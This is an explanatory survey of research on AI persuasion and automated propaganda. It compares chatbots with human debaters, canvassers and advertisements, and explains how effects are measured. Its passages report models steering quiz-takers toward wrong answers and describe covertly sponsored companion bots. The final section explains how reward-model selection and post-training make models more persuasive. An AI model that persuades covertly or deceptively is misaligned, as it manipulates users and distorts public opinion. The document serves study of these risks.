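# AI persuasion and automated propaganda, and whether they can exceed human persuasion

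## What persuasion is and how its effect is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. It mostly involves large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write and hold a conversation, and which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can argue with people one at a time or write propaganda in bulk. They can also influence people who use them for something else. A general-purpose assistant may slant its answers towards one side of a dispute, and a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or romance, may shape its user's views over months.

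Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes this spread and shows that AI moved opinions further than expert human persuaders did in paid text conversations. Effects in ordinary use have been far smaller. Understanding how both findings can be true requires knowing what researchers count as persuasion and how they measure it.

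### Persuasion, manipulation and propaganda

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, without force. This definition covers both a doctor who convinces a patient to quit smoking and a fraudster who convinces someone to hand over their savings. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) uses it only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which deceives them.

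The wide sense of persuasion, which covers both fair and unfair methods, suits experiments better. People and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix the two, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out, and ratings taken before and after a conversation show only how far the opinion moved. In this sense, manipulation is the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement of the reasons. Propaganda is organised communication, true or false, meant to move a public towards the sender's aims. A leaflet can be either one without being the other.

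These definitions are harder to apply in borderline cases. A chatbot that argues for a new tram line by stating only true facts in its favour is persuading, but whether it is also manipulating depends on what its listeners think they are hearing. People know that a barrister or a campaigner leaves out the other side's best points, and they can discount accordingly. If the chatbot presents the same facts as a balanced summary, it misleads them into thinking they have heard both sides. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* gives the selective use of facts as its example of a case with no bright line, and that seems right, because the amount of omission people expect varies so much between settings. If a construction firm organises thousands of these conversations to win a referendum, it is running a propaganda campaign, even if every sentence is true.

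A canvasser who repeats a wrong unemployment figure in good faith persuades with a falsehood but does not manipulate, since deceiving someone takes more than being wrong. The listener is still misinformed, so accuracy needs its own measure. A ministry that builds a campaign on wrong figures it sincerely believes is still making propaganda. Good faith is hard to apply to a language model because it is far from clear that a model believes or disbelieves the false statistic it produces. It is more useful to ask what the people who built and deployed the model knew. A company with no reason to suspect the error is in the canvasser's position, but one that tells its model to produce many claims and never checks any of them has a much weaker excuse.

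A friendly bot with a hidden sponsor is the easiest of these cases to classify. It is manipulative even if every sentence it produces is accurate. Suppose a companion app recommends a brand of vitamins because the manufacturer pays for the recommendation, and the user doesn't know this. The app deceives the user about who is speaking and why, so the user isn't as cautious as they would be with an advertisement. This is also covert persuasion, which is influence that the sender hides from the recipient. If the sponsor were a political party trying to move the electorate, the bot would be an instrument of propaganda as well. If the app disclosed its sponsor and argued openly for the product, the persuasion would be overt, and the user could weigh it with the sponsor's interest in mind.

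### How an experiment measures persuasion

The standard way to measure persuasion is a randomised experiment. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political attitudes, for example, participants first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances by answering three questions on 0–100 scales, which the researchers averaged into one score. Software then randomly assigned each participant to talk either with a persuader or with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted two to ten turns, with a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then answered the same three questions again. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their later answers can be attributed to the conversation.

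The control group has a neutral chat because people's answers drift a little when they are asked the same question twice. In an invented example, both groups start at an average of 40, and after the conversation the persuaded group averages 50 and the control group 41. The control group moved one point without any persuasion, so the effect is (50 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 9 points. In practice, researchers estimate this with a regression, an equation that predicts each person's final rating from their first rating, the issue and the type of conversation. Someone who starts at 90 will probably finish near 90 regardless of the conversation, so accounting for first ratings removes much of the noise.

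The result is an effect in percentage points (pp), which is either the average difference between the persuaded and control groups on a 0–100 scale or the difference in the share of people who do something. These two uses are easy to confuse. An effect of 9 pp on turnout means nine more voters per hundred people. An effect of 9 pp on a rating scale is an average, so everyone may have moved by 9 points, or one person in five by 45 points while the rest stayed put. It does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. Donations can also be measured in pp. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to charity, so 1 pp meant one extra penny per person.

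To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers in the sample spread around their average. The result is an effect in standard deviations, written SD. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, a shift of 6 points is 0.2 SD. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.2, a shift of 0.24 points is also 0.2 SD. This conversion can mislead by making the same shift look larger among people who mostly agree with one another. Their standard deviation on the 0–100 scale might be only 15, in which case a shift of 6 points is 0.4 SD.

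Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only as long as people stay to the end. If a pushy persuader drives away everyone who disagrees, those who remain will look persuaded. In the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of the participants who had found a partner left before giving a final answer, and in two of the studies the dropout rate differed between conditions. The researchers recalculated the comparison under unfavourable assumptions about the missing people, and the AI was still more persuasive than humans.

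Outside the laboratory many people never receive the message at all. Imagine that a campaign picks 10,000 voters at random and sends them a text message, which half of them open, and that a later survey finds the whole 10,000 on average 2 points more favourable than a control group. Those 2 points are the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to be persuaded, including those whom no persuasive message reached. An unopened message presumably changes nobody's mind. The whole shift must then come from the half who opened it:

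effect on those reached = intention-to-treat effect ÷ share reached = 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points

If only one voter in twenty had opened the message, the same 4-point effect among readers would have been only 0.2 points overall. The 4-point figure measures the message's effect on people who read it, while the 2-point figure measures the average effect on everyone the campaign mailed. The other half might not have moved by 4 points if they had read it, since people who ignore political messages may be less interested or more hostile. Chat experiments measure something close to the effect on those reached, among people who agreed to take part for pay. Comparing that effect with an intention-to-treat effect from a real campaign makes the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

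### What human persuaders achieve

The best estimate of the persuasive effect of ordinary election campaigning is close to zero. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns, covering mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising, and added nine experiments of their own with a national canvassing organisation. Wherever they could, they used the effect on people the campaign actually reached, so a failure to reach voters does not explain the result.

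Television advertising does slightly better, though under more favourable test conditions. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential race, with 49 real advertisements and 34,000 people. Some participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, others watched one for car insurance, and all answered a short survey straight afterwards. On average, the campaign advertisements moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The paper's later *Errata* correct eight errors but do not change these averages.

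The table gives effects on vote choice, or on the closest measure available. The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, the researchers could not rule out that there was no effect.

| Human persuasion | Average effect (pp) | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact in the last two months of a general election | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 | Kalla and Broockman |
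| Earlier contact, with an immediate survey | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 | Kalla and Broockman |
| Earlier contact, with a later survey | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 | Kalla and Broockman |
| Contact in primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 | Kalla and Broockman |
| Contact in ballot-measure campaigns | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 | Kalla and Broockman |
| Presidential advertisements, with an immediate survey | 0.7 | about −0.7 to 2.1 | Coppock and colleagues |

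The first row amounts to about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election voters have already heard everything they care to remember, and most of them choose by party label. Campaigns do persuade voters on ballot measures, which carry no party label. Early contact also seems to work when researchers measure its effect immediately, but the effect had disappeared in the few experiments that measured it again later. There was one exception in 2016, when the canvassing organisation ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable and then concentrated on them. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting by polls and intuition. Campaigns test advertisements in much the same way. *How Experiments Help Campaigns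 Persuade Voters* analysed 617 advertisements from an archive of 146 campaign experiments and found small but meaningful differences between them.

Long doorstep conversations are the human format most like a chatbot dialogue, and they have a better record. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier field experiments in which professional canvassers durably shifted political attitudes through extended conversation. Kalla and Broockman reported durable change in one such experiment, *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), but almost none in their other line of work. The 2016 experiment tried to change attitudes towards a group of people, whereas the other work concerned the choice between two party candidates a few weeks before an election.

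Comparisons between AI and human persuasion are nearly worthless unless researchers give both the same issue and audience, and ask the same question afterwards. Suppose a chatbot shifts a policy rating by 10 points in a paid session, while a canvasser persuades one voter in 800. This doesn't make the chatbot 80 times as persuasive, because a rating is easier to change than a vote, the chatbot had a willing listener, and researchers measured its effect within minutes.

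### Three senses of "more persuasive than a human"

Even a fair test measures only one of the things that "more persuasive than a human" can mean: a larger effect per conversation, more people persuaded for the same money, or a larger effect across a whole population.

Conversation experiments measure the effect per conversation. Whether AI exceeds human persuasion by this measure depends on which humans it is compared with, since a random member of the public is easier to outperform than a debating champion. It also depends on the medium, because an advantage in typed text may not carry over to face-to-face conversation.

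AI can be more cost-effective than a human even when the human is more persuasive. A model that is half as persuasive as a canvasser and costs a hundredth as much would cost a fiftieth as much per persuaded voter. In practice the saving looks smaller, because somebody still has to get the voter into the conversation. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of reaching people. It puts persuasion by language model at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. A saving of roughly a quarter to a half would matter to a campaign manager, but it is far smaller than the cost of generating text alone would suggest.

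The average effect of persuasive content on a population is its effect on each person who receives it multiplied by its reach, the share of the population that receives it. Suppose a chatbot moves its users by 10 points and 1% of the electorate talks to it. The electorate then moves by 0.1 points on average. An advertisement that moves viewers by only half a point but reaches 60% of the electorate produces an average shift of 0.3 points, three times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness does across digital content.

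AI is not irresistible in any of these senses. In the setting where it has done best, 48% of participants who initially opposed a stance supported it after discussing it with an AI. That is a striking share for a quarter of an hour of typing, but a majority still did not support the stance.

### The argument in five premises

The worry that AI could move people more than human persuaders do, on a scale that matters to a society, rests on a chain of claims:

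1. AI moves people more per conversation than human persuaders do.
2. Whoever controls such a system can copy this ability cheaply, where a campaign would have to recruit and train people.
3. The copies reach people, who pay attention to them.
4. The change lasts, or repeated conversations add up.
5. Opposing persuasion does not cancel it.

The effects of the steps roughly multiply. If a conversation moves people by 10 points, reaches 5% of the population and keeps a fifth of its effect after some months, the lasting shift across the population is 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, ignoring any replies from opponents. A very small factor at any step makes the total effect small unless another factor is large enough to compensate. Premise 1 is therefore less essential than it looks, because an AI that argued no better than an average person could still have a large effect if it spoke to everyone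 every day.

*Persuasion Tools*, an early discussion of the worry from the Center on Long-Term Risk, starts from a scenario by the writer Wei Dai. A user types in any conclusion and a target audience, and a machine returns the most convincing arguments for that audience. Listening to arguments would then become a security risk. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes examined the risks of AI persuasion more fully in an essay. Barnes doubted that short encounters with an untrusted party could change people in important ways, because evolution should have weeded out anyone so easy to exploit. Barnes saw more danger in prolonged contact. Partners and friends probably influence people far more than media do, and personal attention has always been scarce, so AI companions and assistants that talk with someone for hours a week could have large effects without any superhuman skill. Barnes also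 thought that persuasion would be easy to train, since developers can quickly collect plenty of feedback on whether people were convinced, while it is much harder to check whether an explanation was correct.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did much to popularize the phrase "superhuman persuasion". In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion long before it surpassed humans in general intelligence. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried instead about a single model that talks to the whole world and, without anyone intending it, "subtly convinces you of something". In this version, the effect comes almost entirely from the number of people the model reaches and the accumulation of its influence.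 Tyler Cowen, the economist who hosts the programme, replied that after years as a professor he found people pretty hard to persuade.

The theory behind Cowen's remark comes from the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. He reasons from evolution that communication lasts within a species only if listeners benefit from it on average, because otherwise they would evolve to stop listening. Humans depend on what others tell them more than any other primate does, so they must also be good at checking it. In his Reason essay, *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier adds that exhausted or distracted people become more stubborn, contrary to the popular picture of brainwashing. Of about 4,400 American soldiers held captive during the Korean War, 23 chose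 to go to China, and Mercier doubts that even those were sincere converts.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the large chatbot experiments of 2025 and 2026, Mercier saw no reason to worry about language models, because the internet already holds more articles than anyone will read and attention is scarce. This is an objection to premise 3. His theory is much more compatible with premise 1 than its reputation suggests. He holds that good arguments readily change minds, and that people resist mass media partly because they cannot exchange arguments with those trying to convince them. They can do so with a chatbot. His account is therefore consistent with AI persuading people well in conversation while having little effect on public opinion at large. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly argues that AI makes political content easier to produce, but that most people will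 go on consuming little political news and durable change at scale will remain difficult.

Premise 5 is easy to misread because competition can keep campaigns from changing overall opinion in two ways. Two campaigns may each persuade some voters and cancel each other out, or voters may already have heard so much from every side that another message has no effect. Kalla and Broockman's near-zero result suggests the second explanation. An opponent who does not know which voters are in the experiment cannot reply only to those the campaign contacted, so an effective message would still have left a difference between them and the control group. If AI conversations face the same saturation, buying a better model will help a campaign very little. If they avoid it because a conversation can address a voter's remaining doubts, rival systems could each be highly persuasive and still leave the overall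 balance of opinion about the same.

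## AI against human persuaders in conversation

The first premise is that AI persuades people more per conversation than humans do. Many early tests set AI against ordinary internet users who had little training and little reason to try hard. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger opponents by holding a tournament to find gifted amateurs and hiring champion debaters and professional canvassers. They gave these persuaders time to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most persuasive.

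### Amateurs, debaters and canvassers

The baseline group was 132 laypeople from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The researchers also wondered whether a small minority of people reliably persuade better than everyone else, as a small minority do in forecasting. To find such people, they ran a three-week elimination tournament in which 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth into the main study, and 87 took part.

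The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They included 4 world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for almost nine years on average. They also voted on which policy stances all the persuaders would argue for, which gave them something of an advantage. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

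Tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI. A persuader who matched the AI would have earned £15 per conversation, but the debaters averaged about £8.50.

Six models from four companies served as the AI persuaders across the studies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All were told to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Participants did not learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. The table gives each human group's effect relative to the neutral control chat with ChatGPT-4o.

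| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Human effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | Four days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Three weeks' notice, 8 paid hours, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
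| Professional canvassers | £140 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 paid hours and about 25 practice conversations in total | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Across the three studies, AI moved people by about 12.9 percentage points. Random laypeople moved them little more than a third as much and debaters nearly two thirds as much, so skill clearly matters. More surprisingly, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners. This may be because canvassers are used to talking with people in person and asking for money, rather than typing arguments about government policy.

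After the first study, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. Until then, nobody had told them how persuasive they had been. Over two four-hour sessions, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far they had moved the other person in each of their past conversations. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place.

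After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their results improved by only 1.0 pp (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have helped at all. The benefit is hard to judge from the table because its last row compares the debaters only with the AI in the second study. When the earlier comparison is also limited to the AI in the same study, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 pp rather than 4.6. The gap therefore narrowed by about 2 pp, and part of that may be due to the AI's slightly weaker results in the second study.

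Group averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two studies. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI average of 13.9 pp, and the highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater. The estimates cover 275 people, because the coached debaters are counted twice, and exclude the canvassers.

The result is a little less decisive than it sounds, because the laypeople held about eight conversations each and the coached debaters about 25, which is too few to measure anyone's skill precisely. The statistical model therefore pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, which would make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary than they are. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would have been by chance even if every persuader had been exactly as good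 as the AI. Someone may be able to beat these models, but there is no sign of such a person in the data.

The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp. Its lead was widest among people who initially disagreed with the stance, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to move. The AI won over 48% of initial opponents, while human persuaders won over 24% to 34%, depending on the group. Machines have an obvious edge on facts, but the AI also led when humans relied more on other approaches. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, on their partner's values, or on open questions and listening, and the AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 pp.

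The chat software put the humans at a disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of their messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, though a real campaign worker could paste in prepared paragraphs. Persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to send 54 words, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

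### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on a harder target, voters' opinions of election candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The model was told to stay respectful and factual and to fit its case to each person's stated political preferences. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

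The conversations raised support for the favoured candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Policy arguments worked better than arguments about personality, and opponents moved more than existing supporters. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more traditional political ads* reports that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump, while the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

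Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where chatbots again changed voters' preferences. They also tested chatbots on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where the effect reached double digits. Kalla and Broockman found a similar contrast in human campaigns between ballot measures and general elections.

None of these experiments included a human persuader. The researchers compared their chatbots with television and online advertisements from earlier studies, and Polskie Radio puts the American effects at roughly four times those of video advertisements in 2016 and 2020. That multiple depends on the benchmark, and against the 1.2 points that Coppock and colleagues found for advertisements, the chatbots would be two to three times as effective. Even this overstates the chatbots' advantage, because the 1.2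 points are an average over all viewers, while the 2.3 and 3.9 points apply only to people who preferred the other candidate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) argues more generally against using benchmarks from other studies, since the participants and setting differ.

The journal's referees also raised doubts in the published review file for Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, as the paper was then called. One pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little. Another suspected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot are unusually open to new arguments.

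### Experiments that found little or no lead

Some research has found no advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI directly with humans. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is effectively no difference. An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, covered 121 experiments with earlier kinds of AI and also found no difference between AI and humans in their effect on attitudes.

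Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several of the studies used GPT-3, which dates from 2020. In seven of their twelve comparisons, the AI wrote a single message, with no reply from the reader. In one of these, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai and colleagues gave people short texts on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Messages from the models persuaded people about as well as messages from laypeople. In this format, the AI can't answer objections and the human author has time to write.

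The human side of the comparison was also unusual. Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from one 2025 paper by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, in which the human persuasion came from a short video, not a conversation. In one of the paper's experiments, a teacher gave a personal reason for supporting an immigration policy, according to PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

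Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the newest studies find AI more persuasive than humans because they use the latest models in live conversation. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis is weak evidence for it. When Hölbling and colleagues examined the model and the format separately, neither made a significant difference. When they analyzed both together with the topic, conversation was more persuasive than single messages by about half a standard deviation. But that analysis fitted six parameters to only twelve data points, and it also estimated that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

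*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found a tie between AI and human persuaders that an old model or a one-way format cannot explain. In August 2025, Americans who leaned one way or the other on how many immigrants to admit either chatted live with GPT-4o, chatted live with a person from the opposite side of the debate, or read a text. Each approach aimed to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale, and the human persuaders earned $1 if they succeeded. Polarisation fell by roughly 10 percentage points in each group on Walter's measure, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The text did slightly better than either kind of conversation, even though people enjoyed talking with the AI more and felt that it addressed their concerns better.

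The tie most likely arose because Walter gave the chatbot and the human persuaders the same list of arguments, which readers of the text also saw word for word. If AI's strength is producing many relevant points on demand, this design removes most of that advantage. The groups were also small, with fewer than 300 people in each, compared with about 1,000 conversations for each human group in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, so Walter could easily have missed a moderate lead.

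Some of the movement in Walter's experiment may not be persuasion. The experiment had no control group, and Walter left out people who started at the midpoint. When everyone starts away from the middle, people who answer a little carelessly the second time will tend to move closer to it. An earlier experiment by Walter on American support for Ukraine did include a control chatbot, and the persuasive AI brought people 0.39 steps closer to the middle than the control did.

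A quiz avoids some of the problems of attitude scales, because the answers are right or wrong and researchers can pay both quiz takers and persuaders to do well. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used one in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a study often cited under Schoenegger's name. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for succeeding.

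When Claude was the persuader, quiz takers chose the answer it argued for in 67.5% of cases, compared with 59.9% when the persuader was a human. Claude's lead was small for correct answers (88.6% against 85.1%) and larger for wrong ones (45.7% against 35.4%). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. That fell to 62.4% when a human misled them and to 55.1% when Claude did, about twice as large a drop.

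The result depended on the model. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, quiz takers chose the answer the AI argued for 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for the human persuaders in the first experiment on the same types of question. That difference could be due to chance, but DeepSeek was significantly better than the humans at steering people towards wrong answers.

Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 percentage points on the first question by roughly one point with each question that followed, while the human persuaders stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its false answers followed it 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%, whereas rejecting a human partner's false answer made no difference. A lead in one short conversation may therefore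 shrink when people deal with the same system repeatedly and can check what it tells them, which is harder to do on most political questions.

### A conversation against a one-minute video

The choice of human opponent matters most in the work of Chen and colleagues, who tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments during 2025. In the first, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state fees at state colleges. Others watched a human advocate make the same case in a 30-to-60-second video. The chatbots raised the share in favour by 20.3 percentage points and the advocate raised it by 13.5, both relative to a control group that watched an unrelated video.

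The chatbots clearly beat a campaign advertisement, but this is poor evidence that AI argues better than a person. A minute of video holds about 150 words at an ordinary speaking pace. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words over seven turns and could respond to what the participant had just typed. The 6.8 pp lead therefore combines any advantage of AI with the advantages of a longer message and a two-way exchange. A human with seven turns might also have beaten the video.

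The experiment's second topic was the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead used a figure from their 2025 paper, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 pp for the video, compared with 13.6 pp for the chatbots. The second experiment included newer models but no human persuader, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view.

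The table shows the increase in the share of people who took the persuader's side. The columns involve different topics and participants, so figures can only be compared within the same column.

| Persuader | Immigration, August (pp) | Minimum wage, August (pp) | Both issues, November (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash, then 3) | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
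| GPT (4.1, then 5) | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Short human video | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed) | not tested |

Claude came first each time, GPT and Gemini were usually close together, and Grok was generally last. Differences between adjacent models are often small enough to be chance. The gap between Claude and Grok is less likely to be chance, especially on the minimum wage in November, when Claude scored 16.7 percentage points and Grok 10.7. Every model still beat the video, and on immigration the gap between the best and worst models was only about half the models' average lead over the video.

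These experiments are some of the better evidence that newer models persuade more. The 2025 paper compared an older Claude model with much the same kind of video and found no significant difference between the two. The newer models were more persuasive than a similar video on similar topics. But the participants were different, so better models may not be the whole explanation.

### Speech, trust and other kinds of persuader

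Hackenburg and colleagues had humans and AI conduct the same conversation, which avoids the problem of the video and makes their studies the strongest support for the first premise. Their result applies to typed conversations between strangers. The people they tried to persuade were paid volunteers, and many came back for several sessions, although the AI also led in their first. When the researchers asked again months later, the AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points.

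The studies included no experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. A good salesperson might do better than a debater, who trains to persuade judges rather than an opponent. Familiarity could matter even more than skill. Political messages from friends and messages from doctors to their patients can be unusually effective because the recipient knows and trusts the sender. The AI's lead over strangers may not extend to such senders.

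In speech, AI cannot deliver 300 words in an instant as it can in text, and a human voice may convey warmth or authority that typing does not. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these differences to help human persuaders only modestly. In recent research they cite, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and sympathetic listening during video calls did not increase persuasion.

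AI can persuade by telephone too. The abstract of *The sound of persuasion*, a paper in the journal PNAS, describes an experiment in which AI callers with lifelike voices tried to change the political views of 4,300 Americans. A Russian newspaper report, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), says the calls lasted two or three minutes and concerned either defence spending or aid to the poor. GPT-4o asked people for their opinion and then argued the opposite, and on average their answers moved towards its side. All the callers were AI, so the experiment does not show whether a human would have done better on the phone.

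Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*, describes a study that mainly tested whether a male voice carries more authority in politics. The researchers gave 14 synthetic voices the same instructions, which separated the sound of a voice from the way men and women tend to argue. Whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference. The topic mattered more, and people changed their minds further on defence than on aid to the poor.

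## Why AI conversations persuade, and what happens to accuracy

The leading explanation for AI's success in typed conversation is information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes per conversation. These are specific statements that someone could look up, such as the length of a hospital waiting list. A model can produce several in the time a person takes to type one.

Much of the evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, some of whom later ran the contest between AI and expert persuaders. In three British experiments, the team tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from about 42,000 people. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the transcripts, and a version of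 it with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Professional fact-checkers examined a sample, and their results agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The researchers varied the format, the model, its instructions and its training. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
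| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| A reward model, added to open models | 2.3 |
| A reward model, added to commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.6 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |

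Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5.

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own undisclosed way, size made no clear difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both thought to be much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in training computation. An update can therefore change how persuasive a model is without making it bigger.

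The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight, including a basic one that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. An instruction to present facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 percentage points (27%). Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. They may still work well for human persuaders, since people may find a machine's sympathy less convincing. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a percentage point.

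Post-training aimed at persuasion increased the persuasive effect by as much as 51%. The most effective method used a reward model, a second model that scores text by how well it is likely to serve a goal. The researchers trained one on 56,283 past conversations and how far each person's opinion had moved, until it could predict the outcome of an unfinished conversation. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the software sent the highest-scoring one.

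Suppose someone objects that a new tram line costs too much. One draft might repeat the benefits of trams, another might express sympathy, and a third might compare the cost with that of widening the road. If similar comparisons shifted people's views most in past conversations, the software will probably send the third draft. This gives the persuading model more chances to produce a good reply without training it further.

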